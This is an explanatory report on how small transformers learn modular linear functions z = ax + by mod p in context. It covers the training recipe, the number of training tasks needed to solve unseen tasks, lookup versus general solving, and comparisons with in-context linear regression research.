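# In-context learning of modular linear functions and generalization to unseen tasks

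## What is a modular linear function, and what does learning one in context mean?

A modular linear function is a rule of the form z = ax + by mod p, where x and y are whole numbers, a and b are fixed coefficients, and z is the remainder after dividing ax + by by p. Machine-learning researchers use families of these functions to study how a neural network works out an unfamiliar rule from a handful of examples. *Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) introduced this setting. He and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current large language models, on some of the functions possible for a given p and tested them on the rest. The input never included the coefficients a and b. Networks trained on few functions could solve only those functions, but with enough training functions they also solved ones they had not seen. He and colleagues present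 the work as a study of skill composition, in which a model combines simple skills it has learned to do things absent from its training data. Whether the results support that interpretation depends on what the networks compute.

### Arithmetic modulo a prime

Arithmetic modulo p works like the hours on a clock face. For p = 29, the value He and colleagues mostly use, the numbers run from 0 to 28 and then return to 0. So 20 + 15 = 35 becomes 6, and 6 × 9 = 54 becomes 25. Taking the remainder after division by 29 at every step or only at the end gives the same result.

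Addition, subtraction and multiplication work modulo any p, but division can fail when p is not prime. Modulo 10, the equation 4x = 5 has no solution, because 4x is always even, while 4x = 6 has two, x = 4 and x = 9. When p is prime, every non-zero number c has exactly one inverse, a number whose product with c leaves remainder 1, and dividing by c means multiplying by this inverse. To see why, suppose we multiply c by each number from 0 to p − 1. If two of the products, cu and cv, left the same remainder, p would divide c(u − v), and since p is prime it would have to divide c or u − v. It can divide neither, because both are non-zero and smaller than p in absolute value. The p products therefore leave p different remainders, and exactly one of those remainders is 1. Modulo 29, the inverse of 5 is 6, since 5 × 6 = 30 leaves remainder 1.

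In this report, a *task* is one function z = ax + by mod p, and its *task vector* is the pair (a, b). Each coefficient can take p values, so there are p² tasks, or 841 for p = 29. There are also 841 *input pairs* (x, y) for p = 29, so each task can be written as a 29-by-29 table of answers. The task (0, 0) gives 0 for every input, and (1, 1) is modular addition.

### Transformers, in-context learning and grokking

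A transformer reads its input as a sequence of *tokens*. In a language model, a token is a word or part of one; here, each number from 0 to 28 is a token. The network replaces each token with an *embedding*, a list of numbers (512 in these models) that training adjusts. The embeddings start out random, so the token for 6 is initially no more related to the token for 5 than to any other, and the network must learn any arithmetic during training.

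The lists, or vectors, then pass through a stack of *layers*; He and colleagues use two, four or six. Each layer consists of several *attention heads* (four here) followed by an *MLP*, short for multilayer perceptron. A head moves information between positions in the sequence. In the definition that Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) give in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, it adds to the vector hₜ at position t the sum, over all positions j up to t, of

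σ(Qhₜ · Khⱼ) Vhⱼ

where training sets the matrices Q, K and V. The product of Qhₜ and Khⱼ measures how well position j matches position t, the function σ turns the match into a weight, and Vhⱼ is the content that the head adds. Later positions do not enter the sum, so a prediction can draw only on what came before it. The MLP works on each position separately and applies a non-linear function to its vector. After the last layer the network compares the vector at a position with the embedding of every token, which yields a score for each of the 29 possible answers.

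Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, describe in-context learning as the ability to take a prompt of input-output pairs and a new input, and to produce the matching output without updating the model's parameters, as training would. Their example is a language model that continues "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" with "dog". They add that it is unclear how far such models learn a new task from the examples rather than retrieving one of the many tasks in their training data. This is hard to settle for French vocabulary because nobody can list every task in the training text, whereas all 841 modular functions can be listed.

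*Grokking* is generalization that appears abruptly, long after a network has fitted its training data. He and colleagues credit its discovery to Power and colleagues, who found it in networks trained on modular arithmetic. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a typical run in which a one-layer transformer learned multiplication modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,544 products of non-zero numbers. By about epoch 500 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), it reproduced the training products but still failed on the others. Its error on the others dropped sharply only between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. The network could store the rule in its weights because the rule was the same for every input, whereas in He and colleagues' setting the rule changes from one prompt to the next.

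### What the model receives

He and colleagues write a task out as a sequence of triples x₁ y₁ z₁ x₂ y₂ z₂ and so on, up to 32 triples, all produced with the same (a, b). A short prompt for the task (6, 6), one of the tasks they keep out of training and analyse closely, looks like this:

1 2 **18** 3 1 **24** 5 4 **?**

The sequence has no brackets or equals signs, and the pair (6, 6) does not appear in it. In training, the network predicts only every third token, z, because x and y are drawn at random and can't be predicted from earlier tokens. Each worked triple counts as one *shot*, so the question mark above is a two-shot prediction. Since attention heads use only earlier positions, a sequence of 32 triples trains the network on every number of shots from zero to 31 at once. At zero shots the network can do little but guess, because for any input pair other than (0, 0), each of the 29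 possible answers is correct under exactly 29 of the 841 tasks.

A person could solve this prompt with school algebra. The first triple gives a + 2b = 18 and the second gives 3a + b = 24. Substituting a = 18 − 2b into the second equation gives 54 − 5b = 24. Since 54 is 25 modulo 29, 5b = 1, so b is the inverse of 5, which is 6. Then a = 18 − 12 = 6. For the input pair (5, 4), the output is 6 · 5 + 6 · 4 = 54, which is 25 modulo 29.

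One example is not enough to identify the task. The triple (1, 2) → 18 gives the equation a + 2b = 18 (mod 29). For every a, exactly one b satisfies it, b = 15(18 − a) mod 29, where 15 is the inverse of 2. The tasks (0, 9), (1, 23) and (2, 8) therefore fit the example as well as (6, 6) does, and 29 tasks fit in all. The same argument works for any input pair except (0, 0). At least one of x and y is non-zero, so we can divide by it, which leaves p of the p² candidate tasks. The pair (0, 0) gives 0 under every task, so it rules out none of them.

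A second example usually cuts the p candidates to one. Eliminating b from the two equations, and then a, gives

(x₁y₂ − x₂y₁) a = z₁y₂ − z₂y₁ and (x₁y₂ − x₂y₁) b = x₁z₂ − x₂z₁.

If the factor x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ is not zero modulo p, it has an inverse, and the two examples determine both coefficients. In the worked example, the factor is 1 − 6 = −5. If the factor is zero, one input pair is a multiple of the other modulo p, and its equation adds no information. For instance, (2, 4) → 7 is (1, 2) → 18 doubled, since 36 is 7 modulo 29.

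Two random examples are linearly independent with probability (1 − 1/p²)(1 − 1/p). The first factor is the probability that the first input pair differs from (0, 0), and the second is the probability that the second pair is not one of the p multiples of the first. For p = 29, the product is about 96%, assuming independent draws from all 841 input pairs.

After the first two examples, therefore, a network rarely lacks the information it needs. Yet Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, trained six-layer transformers in the same setting and found that accuracy rose steadily as the number of examples in the prompt increased from one to 32. A network that solved the two equations exactly would gain almost nothing from the later examples, so these networks must be doing something less direct. A network can also reach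 a correct answer without finding a and b, by rescaling earlier examples and adding them up.

### Two ways to generalize

He et al. divide both the tasks and the input pairs. They train on n of the 841 tasks, and only a share α of the 841 input pairs, the *data fraction*, may appear in training prompts. A network can then generalize to unseen input pairs on a task from its training, which they call in-distribution generalization, or to a task that training never included, which they call out-of-distribution generalization. Crossing the two divisions gives four sets of prompts, for which Qchohi and Rossi use the short labels in the table.

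| | Seen input pairs | Unseen input pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Seen tasks** | "ID Train": the only set used in training | "ID Val": a familiar task on new inputs |
| **Unseen tasks** | "OOD Train": a new task on familiar inputs | "OOD Val": a new task on new inputs |

The family has 841 × 841 = 707,281 table entries. With 256 training tasks and a data fraction of 0.6, one of the combinations that He and colleagues examine, the training set works out to about 18% of these entries. Another 28% or so combine an unseen task with an unseen input pair, and they make up the hardest set.

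Each of the three held-out sets exposes a different shortcut. A network that had only memorized the table entries from its training prompts would fail on unseen input pairs. A network that had learned the rule for each training task, and used the examples to pick the right one, would pass that test but fail on unseen tasks. This second network learns in context only in the weak sense that its answer depends on the examples, and it is the case that worried Garg et al. He et al. find networks of both kinds, and two other kinds that can handle unseen tasks, depending on n and α.

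"Out-of-distribution" is a strong term for the unseen tasks, which come from the same family as the training tasks, have coefficients in the same range from 0 to 28, and appear in prompts of the same format. For example, a network tested on the unseen task (6, 6) may have trained on other tasks with a = 6 and on others with b = 6, so that only the combination is new.

### From linear regression to a discrete task

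Before this work, the standard test bed for in-context learning was ordinary linear regression, in which the inputs, coefficients and answers are real numbers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this problem is attractive because statisticians already know the right answers, so researchers can ask which known algorithm a trained transformer resembles. Garg and colleagues trained a twelve-layer transformer on random linear functions of 20 variables. With 20 examples in the prompt, exactly enough to determine the function, its normalized squared error was 0.02, and with 40 examples it fell to 0.0006. The transformer came close to least squares, the best possible method for this problem, which reaches zero error with 20 examples.

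Several groups then asked how the transformers did it, and for a time the leading answer was gradient descent, the procedure that begins with a guess at the coefficients and repeatedly shifts it in the direction that reduces the error. Akyürek and colleagues, in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), proved that a transformer can carry out one such step in a fixed number of layers. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found a simpler route. One step from a starting guess of zero predicts, for a new input x, the value

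(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

where N is the number of examples and η the step size. The formula has the form of an attention head without the function σ: each earlier answer yᵢ enters with a weight that measures how well its input xᵢ matches x. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of this simplified kind on regression tasks, its weights matched the construction.

Later work suggests that transformers may use a different algorithm. Fu and colleagues trained standard transformers on regression and compared the predictions of successive layers with successive steps of known algorithms. The layers best matched Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the error and needs far fewer steps than gradient descent. Each middle layer matched roughly three Newton iterations, while gradient descent would have needed exponentially many steps to do the same. *In-context learning of solution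 to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) also gives evidence against gradient descent. On a regression with one input variable, gradient descent needed four steps to match the closed-form solution, more than a transformer of the size tested seems able to carry out. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their own result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

He and colleagues contrast their results with this literature. They write that in the continuous case a transformer develops a method for minimizing an error step by step, while in the modular case it first learns its training tasks and later, given enough of them, finds a general solution by combining what it has learned. They aim to probe how a model uses the tasks it learned in training to solve new ones, and they say little about why they chose a discrete task.

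*Paper club He et al on modular arithmetic part I*, a LessWrong commentary, offers a reason. It argues that modular arithmetic shows a spontaneous grokking transition, in which generalization becomes possible only beyond some threshold of training time or sample diversity, and that linear regression does not. This is too strong as a general claim about regression. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), which He and colleagues name as an inspiration, Raventós and colleagues found such a threshold in in-context regression. Their transformers trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like an ideal reasoner who assumes that every prompt comes from one of the training tasks, and they could not solve new ones, while those trained on many more tasks could. Delayed generalization also occurs in regression, and Qchohi and Rossi use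 a simplified regression model to explain why it happens in the modular setting.

A better reason for the discrete task is that nearly correct coefficients get no partial credit. Suppose the true task is (6, 6) and a network settles on (6, 7). For the input pair (1, 14), the true answer is 3 and the network's is 17, as far apart as two numbers on a circle of 29 can be. Any wrong task agrees with the right one on exactly 29 of the 841 input pairs, the same rate as random guessing, so gradient descent on the coefficients would have no slope to follow. This property also makes memorization easier to detect. To show that their regression model had not simply reused a function from training, Garg and colleagues had to estimate how well the best of 32 million stored functions would have done, and it would still have reduced the error to about 0.2. In the modular family, a network that answers an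 unseen task with the wrong stored task scores about 3%.

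## How must the training tasks and batches be arranged for a transformer to learn them?

The lack of partial credit probably also makes these functions hard to train on. When He et al. chose tasks and filled batches at random, as is usual, their transformers did little better than guessing. They got the networks to learn by controlling which tasks went into training and how each batch combined them. The network and most of the training procedure are standard.

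### The network and the training schedule

Each MLP expands its 512-number input to 2,048 numbers and then shrinks it back. The MLP and the four attention heads together have about 3.1 million weights per layer, which gives 6.3, 12.6 and 18.9 million for the two-, four- and six-layer models. The models encode position with rotary embeddings, which rotate the vectors Qhₜ and Khⱼ by angles proportional to t and j, so that the match between two positions depends on the distance between them. This suits a sequence in which x, y and z recur every three tokens. Reusing the token embeddings to score the answers is called weight tying.

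Each training step uses a batch of 1,024 prompts with 32 examples each, and training lasts 200,000 steps. A model therefore trains on about 205 million prompts and predicts about 6.6 billion answers. With 256 training tasks and a data fraction of 0.6, the training tables hold only about 129,000 different answers, so each appears about 50,000 times. Prompts practically never repeat, because there are far more possible sequences of 32 input pairs than training could cover.

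The optimizer is AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight and also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. This shrinking, called weight decay, is strong here. With a decay setting of 2.0 and a peak learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, each step at the peak removes 0.03% of a weight. At that rate, a weight with no other updates would halve in about 2,300 steps. The learning rate rises to its peak over the first 5% of training and then falls gradually to a tenth of that value.

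He and colleagues chose these settings by trying four learning rates and four weight decays on two-layer models. They then used the same values for four- and six-layer models and report that the settings also performed well there. They do not describe a separate search for the deeper models, which matters when comparing depths. The experiments took about 90 days of computing time on Nvidia A100 chips, and exploratory runs took about 90 more.

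### Choosing tasks in rectangles

Picture the 841 tasks as points on a 29-by-29 grid, with a along one side and b along the other. He and colleagues always pick training tasks four at a time, at the corners of a rectangle: (a, b), (a + Δa, b), (a, b + Δb) and (a + Δa, b + Δb). Starting from (2, 5) with Δa = 7 and Δb = 6, the four tasks are:

| | b = 5 | b = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| **a = 2** | 2x + 5y | 2x + 11y |
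| **a = 9** | 9x + 5y | 9x + 11y |

The task at each corner shares its a with one other corner and its b with another. He and colleagues reason that a new task should be easier when one of its coefficients is familiar, because the network can reuse part of what it has learned.

The rectangle would help a network that computed something like ax and by separately and then added them, because the network could use 5y for both (2, 5) and (9, 5). It would not help a network that stored every task as an unrelated table. Similar answers would not explain any benefit, since any two tasks agree on just 29 input pairs, whether or not they share a coefficient. For any input pair, the answers at two opposite corners have the same sum, mod 29, as the answers at the other two, so the answers at three corners determine the fourth. For (3, 4), the tasks (2, 5) and (9, 11) give 26 and 13, the tasks (9, 5)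 and (2, 11) give 18 and 21, and both sums are 39.

The rectangular rule makes more difference when there are few training tasks. Every task shares a coefficient with 56 others. If we picked eight training tasks at random, about three in five would share no coefficient with another task in the set, whereas the rule ensures that each shares one with at least two others. If we picked 256 at random, each would share a coefficient with about 17 others on average, and the set would contain about 1,400 complete rectangles, compared with the 64 that the rule needs to make up 256 tasks. Random choice therefore supplies plenty of shared coefficients in large training sets. Most unseen tasks also share a coefficient with a training task in that case, which matters when judging how new those tasks are.

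### Filling a batch

Every training task appears equally often in every batch. A batch of 1,024 prompts has 128 prompts per task when there are eight tasks, four when there are 256 and two when there are 512. If tasks were instead drawn independently at random, an average batch would miss about five of 256 tasks and include about a dozen at least twice as often as their equal share. With 512 tasks, it would miss about 69. He and colleagues imposed equal shares because training otherwise tended to settle in a state where the network solved a handful of tasks and memorized the training set.

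They also gave all the tasks in a batch the same input sequences. The table below shows a batch with two tasks and two input sequences, cut to two examples per prompt.

| Task | First input sequence | Second input sequence |
|---|---|---|
| **(2, 5)** | 3 4 **26** 1 2 **12** | 6 1 **17** 0 7 **6** |
| **(9, 5)** | 3 4 **18** 1 2 **19** | 6 1 **1** 0 7 **6** |

Within a column, only the answers differ between tasks. (The final answers match because x is 0 there and both tasks have b = 5.) He and colleagues believe this alignment helps because the same input pair would otherwise appear at different positions within a batch, which could confuse the model.

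Using the same inputs for every task is like running a drug trial that gives both treatments to the same patients. The update that a prompt produces depends on both its task and its randomly drawn input pairs. When tasks share inputs, any difference between rows of the table must come from the task, whereas separate inputs would mix differences between tasks with differences between inputs. The drawback is less variety, since a batch for 256 tasks contains only four different input sequences, and a batch for 512 tasks contains two.

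### What happens without the arrangement

Without the rectangles and the batch design, the training loss typically stalled at around 3.0. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer, averaged over all predictions. Guessing uniformly among the 29 answers would give a loss of ln 29, or about 3.37. A perfect solver with no prior knowledge of the tasks would have a loss of about 0.2, because the prompt never determines the first answer and rarely determines the second.

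A loss of 3.0 is therefore a very small improvement. A network could reach it by solving roughly one training task in nine and guessing on the rest, which is the kind of result that equal shares are meant to prevent. He and colleagues write that a model trained on independently drawn batches "cannot learn any tasks". This is slightly too strong if those runs also stalled at 3.0, since a loss below 3.37 requires learning something.

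The runs that stalled at 3.0 lacked both the task selection and the batch design, so one cannot tell from the figure which of them mattered. For the batch design alone, He and colleagues report only that they could not make the model train without it. They report no run with equal shares but no shared inputs, or with shared inputs but unequal shares, so their belief about why alignment helps is untested.

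They tested the rectangular rule separately by training six-layer models on randomly chosen tasks, with the same batch design, and mapping accuracy against the number of tasks and the data fraction. They report the result in a diagram, without a comparison in the text. The test also used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, instead of the 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ in the main six-layer experiment, and each point shows the better of two runs with different random seeds, whereas the main experiment shows the best of three. Because the best of three runs tends to beat the best of two even when the method is the same, a small advantage for rectangles would be weak evidence that they help.

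The test is also limited because random choice cannot remove rectangles from a large training set. In a set with no complete rectangle, any two values of b can occur together at no more than one value of a, because a second such a would complete a rectangle. The 29 values of b form 406 pairs. If every a had six tasks, each a would use up 15 pairs, for a total of 435, which is too many. A set without rectangles can therefore have at most 168 tasks. Any choice of 256 tasks contains rectangles, so a comparison at that size can only test whether arranging them deliberately adds anything. Testing whether shared coefficients matter at all would require tasks with no coefficient in common. There can be at most 29 of these, since each must have its own a and its own b.

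### Which tasks the network learns first

Even with the full recipe, a network does not learn all its training tasks at the same time. He and colleagues followed each task separately in a four-layer model trained on 256 tasks with a data fraction of 0.8, scoring the last answer in the prompt. The model learned six tasks almost instantly: (5, 26), (21, 23), (28, 27), (3, 9), (10, 10) and (5, 9). It learned the others later. So the recipe does not prevent the state in which the network solves only a handful of tasks, but it seems to help the network leave that state.

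The six tasks are weak evidence on whether familiar coefficients make learning easier. Two of their 15 pairs share a coefficient, since (5, 9) has the same a as (5, 26) and the same b as (3, 9). Six tasks picked at random would contain one such pair on average, and two would not be unusual. The tasks that came next would be more informative. About 31% of the other 835 tasks share a coefficient with at least one of the first six. If familiar coefficients do help, the training tasks in this group should be learned earlier than the rest. The per-task curves contain the data for this comparison, but He and colleagues do not report it.

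Their explanation may also apply to only part of training, because it assumes that the network's knowledge of a task is organized by the coefficients a and b. A network that answers by rescaling earlier examples and adding them up can do so without finding a or b, so familiar coefficients should matter less once it works that way.

### Task number and training per task

He and colleagues conclude that the ability to solve unseen tasks is "predominantly determined by" the number of training tasks. But all the networks they compared were trained with the recipe. They could not make a model train without the batch design, so a large number of tasks is not sufficient by itself.

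The number of tasks is also not the only thing that varies between the networks they compare. Because the batch size and the number of steps stay fixed, adding tasks means less training on each one:

| Training tasks | Prompts per task in a batch | Prompts per task over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 25.6 million |
| 64 | 16 | 3.2 million |
| 256 | 4 | 800,000 |
| 512 | 2 | 400,000 |

The middle column also gives the number of different input sequences in a batch. A network that trains less on each task has less opportunity to memorize it, so reduced repetition could explain some of the apparent effect of variety.

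In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós and colleagues trained with batches of 128, 256 and 512 prompts for 1 million, 500,000 and 250,000 steps, so for a given number of tasks, each task got the same number of prompts in all three settings. The models' final behaviour stayed the same within this range, which suggests that batch size and training length matter mainly through the amount of practice on each task. A matching experiment in the modular setting would lengthen training in proportion to the number of tasks, so a network with 512 tasks would train for twice as many steps as one with 256. If the ability to solve unseen tasks still appeared at the same number of tasks, reduced repetition could not be the cause.

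Which tasks are in the training set could matter as much as how many there are. For linear functions of real numbers, *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes a way to vary this. Each task is a direction in space, and the training tasks come from a cap on a sphere, which can be widened until it covers the whole sphere. The test tasks lie at chosen angles from the cap's centre. Modular tasks have no such angle between them, but an experimenter could restrict the training set to part of the grid, for example to the 435 tasks with a below 15. This set has more than 256 tasks and contains many rectangles, but it has no task with a from 15 to 28. To solve tasks with a = 20, a network trained on it would have to handle a coefficient that never occurred in training.

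## How many training tasks does it take before a transformer solves unseen ones?

For p = 29, a six-layer transformer solves unseen tasks once it has trained on about 256 of the 841 possible tasks. He and colleagues found this by training networks on many combinations of the number of training tasks n and the data fraction α, then scoring each network on all four sets of prompts.

### The phase diagram

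They plot the scores with n on one axis and α on the other, and divide the plot into four regions. They call these regions phases, by analogy with physicists' diagrams of the temperatures and pressures at which a substance is solid, liquid or gas. A network passes a set if it gets at least 75% of the answers right, counting only the last answer in each prompt, which it gives after 31 worked examples.

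| Phase | Seen tasks, unseen input pairs | Unseen tasks, seen input pairs | Unseen tasks, unseen input pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In-distribution memorization** | fails | fails | fails |
| **In-distribution generalization** | passes | fails | fails |
| **Out-of-distribution memorization** | passes | passes | fails |
| **Out-of-distribution generalization** | passes | passes | passes |

In the third phase, the network can solve unseen tasks, but only on input pairs that appeared in training. "Memorization" has an unusual meaning here, because the network cannot have memorized the answers to an unseen task, which no training prompt contained.

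Whether a network can solve unseen tasks depends mainly on the number of training tasks, while whether it can handle unseen input pairs depends mainly on the data fraction α. On seen tasks, accuracy on unseen input pairs rises with α. He and colleagues compare this to the original grokking experiments, where generalization also depended on the amount of data. Qchohi and Rossi, who varied α from 0.3 to 0.8, likewise found that networks solved unseen tasks from 256 training tasks upwards. This held at every α when the input pairs were familiar, but only at the highest task counts and with a suitable α when they were not.

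The replication also helps separate the effect of task variety from that of the amount of data. A training set with 256 tasks and α = 0.3 contains about 65,000 different table entries, as does one with 128 tasks and α = 0.6. Only the networks trained on 256 tasks solved unseen tasks with familiar inputs, so the number of different table entries cannot explain the change.

The figure of 256 is approximate. Qchohi and Rossi tried 128 and 256 tasks but nothing in between, so the threshold in their networks could lie anywhere in that range. The task counts that He and colleagues discuss are also powers of two.

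Their diagram may also show better results than training usually produces, because each point is the best of three runs with different random seeds and uses early stopping, so the network was scored at some point before the end of training. If a single run had an even chance of passing the cut-off, the best of three would pass it 88% of the time. Early stopping matters because, at α = 0.6, the six-layer networks with 256 training tasks learned to solve unseen tasks and then lost much of that ability, so a diagram of the final networks would put the boundary higher. However, the replication reports medians over four runs, so selecting lucky seeds is unlikely to have created the threshold.

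### How well could lookup work?

He and colleagues attribute the transition to a change in strategy. With few training tasks, the network stores them and uses the examples in the prompt to pick one. This strategy is called *lookup* here, and *Paper club He et al on modular arithmetic part I* compares it to a switchboard of presets. As the number of tasks grows, He and colleagues write, the model "fails to store them all" and has to work out the answer from the examples.

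Suppose a network has stored all n training tasks exactly and looks up the one that fits the prompt, which comes from one of those tasks. A wrong task agrees with the right one on 1 in p input pairs, so it fits k random examples with probability 1/pᵏ. About n/pᵏ wrong stored tasks therefore still fit after k examples. For n = 256, that is about 9 tasks after one example and 0.3 after two.

The number of wrong tasks that fit averages 0.3 but varies between prompts. In 96% of prompts, the first two input pairs are linearly independent, and no wrong task fits. In nearly all the others, one pair is a multiple of the other, and about nine wrong tasks fit. So two examples are usually enough for lookup, as they are for a solver that works from the equations. The table gives the same calculation for other values of n. None of these figures was measured on a trained network.

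| Training tasks | Wrong stored tasks that fit after one example | Wrong stored tasks that fit after two | Accuracy of perfect lookup on a seen task after one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 64 | 2.2 | 0.07 | 43% |
| 256 | 8.8 | 0.30 | 14% |
| 512 | 17.6 | 0.61 | 9% |

A perfect solver without stored tasks would answer about 7% of queries correctly after one example, because it can be sure of the answer only when the query is a multiple of the first input pair and must otherwise guess. Both this solver and lookup among 256 stored tasks would be right about 97% of the time after two examples, and practically always after 31. Accuracy on seen tasks therefore doesn't distinguish the two strategies, at least on the last answer, which is the one the phase diagram uses.

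The first two answers in a prompt do carry some information about memorization. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares a network's predictions on each training task with those of a predictor that generalizes, and counts the task as memorized if the network does better. In the modular setting, a network trained on 256 tasks could beat the general solver by only a few percentage points on the first answer and about seven on the second. With eight training tasks, the gap on the second answer would be over 80 points.

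The strategies perform very differently on unseen tasks. Suppose the task is (6, 6) and the single example is (1, 2) → 18. The tasks (0, 9), (1, 23) and (2, 8) also fit this example, but for the query (5, 4) they give 7, 10 and 13 instead of 25. Unless the query is a multiple of the example's input pair, the 29 tasks that fit one example give 29 different answers, so if the true task is not stored, every stored task that fits gives a wrong answer. With more examples, fewer stored tasks fit, until none does, and a network that falls back on any of them scores about 3%. The general solver is right about 97% of the time after two examples, on both seen and unseen tasks.

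By the same reasoning, a network that relies on lookup should have a higher loss on unseen tasks than one that guesses uniformly. It spreads its probability over the nine or so stored tasks that fit and leaves almost nothing for the right answer, so its loss rises above the 3.37 of a uniform guess. He and colleagues observed this pattern when they measured the loss at the end of training on unseen tasks with unseen input pairs, for α = 0.6, as the number of examples in the prompt increased. In six-layer networks with very few training tasks, each further example raised the loss. With 256 tasks, the loss jumped after the first example and later fell. With 512, there was no jump at any of the three depths they tried. They attribute the jump to memorization, and the calculation above supports that explanation.

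He and colleagues also report that networks trained on more tasks needed fewer examples in the prompt to generalize, which counts against pure lookup. On seen tasks, perfect lookup would need more examples as the number of stored tasks grew, because there would be more candidates to rule out. The improvement suggests that networks trained on many tasks had begun to use another method, though it could also mean that networks trained on few tasks were far from perfect at lookup.

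### The drop in accuracy on seen tasks

As n grows, accuracy on unseen tasks rises and accuracy on the training set falls. He et al. describe this as a trade-off between memorization and generalization, and as a sign that the network has changed its algorithm. They say the network does equally well on seen and unseen tasks after the change.

The problem itself does not require such a trade-off. If a network with 256 training tasks switched from perfect lookup to a perfect general method, its accuracy on the last answer would stay the same. Its average accuracy over all 32 answers would fall by less than half a percentage point, since accuracy would drop noticeably only on the first two. A visible drop therefore means that these networks give up lookup, which they carry out well on the training tasks, for a general method that they carry out imperfectly on all tasks.

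In theoretical work on related problems, training on more tasks improves performance on unseen tasks but sometimes worsens it on the training tasks, depending on the learner. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), training error rises with the number of tasks, faster when prompts are short, while performance on new tasks improves, especially when prompts are long. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares two kinds of learner, each trained on a fixed total of 1.2 million prompts covering 24 to 192 tasks. With more tasks, a kernel learner, whose internal features stay fixed, improved on unseen tasks but got worse on the training tasks. A feature learner, which adapts its features to the data, mainly just improved on unseen tasks.

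The networks also probably do not run out of room. Storing the coefficients of 256 tasks takes 512 numbers between 0 and 28. Even the complete training tables for 256 tasks at α = 0.6 contain only about 129,000 answers, while the six-layer network has 18.9 million weights. A more plausible version of the explanation is that storing many tasks uses more of the network's capacity than computing the answer, and that training favours the solution that uses less. Weight decay would push training in this direction.

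If so, stronger weight decay should lower the number of tasks at which the switch happens. Nobody seems to have tested this directly in the modular setting. Qchohi and Rossi used half the weight decay of the original experiments and found the same threshold. But they trained the 256-task networks for half as long, and their grid was too coarse to show a shift smaller than a factor of two.

### Depth and the size of the prime

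The maps for four-layer and two-layer networks broadly resemble the six-layer one, with unseen tasks becoming solvable only with many training tasks. Shallower networks are less accurate on both the training set and unseen tasks. In the two-layer networks, training accuracy falls drastically as the ability to solve unseen tasks appears. He and colleagues found this ability only in networks with at least two layers.

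The two-layer networks also skip the phase of generalizing to new input pairs on seen tasks only. As n grows, they go straight from in-distribution memorization to solving unseen tasks. He and colleagues attribute this to low capacity. They remark in an appendix that the four phases still appear at other depths, which is hard to reconcile with the missing phase at depth two.

With 256 training tasks and α = 0.6, the four-layer network could solve unseen tasks from examples at the end of training, but the two-layer network could not. A lack of room to memorize tasks therefore can't be the whole reason networks switch to the general method, since the smallest networks would then switch at the smallest number of tasks. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the two-layer network's failure, because the learning rate and weight decay came from a search on two-layer networks. To generalize to new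 tasks, a network apparently needs both enough task variety to discourage lookup and enough capacity to carry out the general method. With 256 tasks, a two-layer network has too little capacity for either strategy.

He et al. trained six-layer networks with p = 37, which has 1,369 possible tasks, and p = 47, which has 2,209. They report that these networks needed to see more tasks than networks trained with smaller primes before they could solve new ones. They show this as curves and don't state a threshold for either prime.

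This does not show what the threshold depends on. If it is a fixed share of all tasks, the threshold of 256 at p = 29 would become about 417 at p = 37 and 672 at p = 47. If it grows in proportion to p, it would be about 327 and 415. A grid of 256, 512 and 1,024 tasks could separate the two possibilities at p = 47 but not at p = 37, where both predictions fall between 256 and 512.

The runs with larger primes used a learning rate lowered to 10⁻⁴ but otherwise the same settings, so the networks had to learn more tasks, each with a larger table, in the same number of steps. Some of the rise across primes could therefore come from less training per task. It can't come from difficulty in telling stored tasks apart, because a larger prime makes lookup easier. With 256 stored tasks at p = 47, only 5.4 wrong tasks on average would fit the first example, and 0.12 would fit the first two.

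### The earlier threshold in linear regression

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on a limited number of random linear functions of eight variables, with up to 16 noisy examples per prompt. They compared each network with two ideal methods. The first knows the list of training tasks and predicts with a weighted average of them, in which the coefficient vector wᵢ of each task gets a weight proportional to

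exp(−(1/2σ²) Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)²)

where the sum runs over the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. A task that fits the examples badly gets a tiny weight. If the noise shrank to zero, any task that missed an example would get no weight at all, and the method would turn into lookup. The second method, ridge regression, is a version of least squares that pulls the coefficients towards zero. It ignores the list and is the best possible method for new tasks.

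The networks matched the first method with up to about 64 training tasks, then moved gradually towards the second, ridge regression, as the number of tasks grew. To test whether this gradual change hid a sharp one, Raventós and colleagues gave the networks more practice on each task, using larger batches or longer training. With up to about 16,000 tasks, the extra practice made the networks specialize more in their training tasks, as expected. But from a point between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, it brought them closer to ridge regression, even though the first method would have given a lower training loss. They conclude that with unlimited practice the change would be sudden. In smaller, four-layer networks, the turning point was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and it stayed there when they trained four times as long.

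This locates a threshold better than a cut-off at 75% accuracy, which draws a sharp line through the results whether or not the networks change abruptly. The modular experiments have no equivalent, since they use the same batch size and number of steps across the map, so the evidence for a "phase" is weaker there than in regression.

Raventós and colleagues considered whether their regression transformers had simply stored too many tasks to remember each one precisely. They modelled this by replacing every stored task with a blurred version and choosing the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this model, so imprecise memory could not account for its success. Stronger weight decay consistently lowered the threshold, over a thousandfold range, but made the networks less accurate overall. Greater depth or width raised the threshold in the small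 networks, as expected if larger networks can store more tasks.

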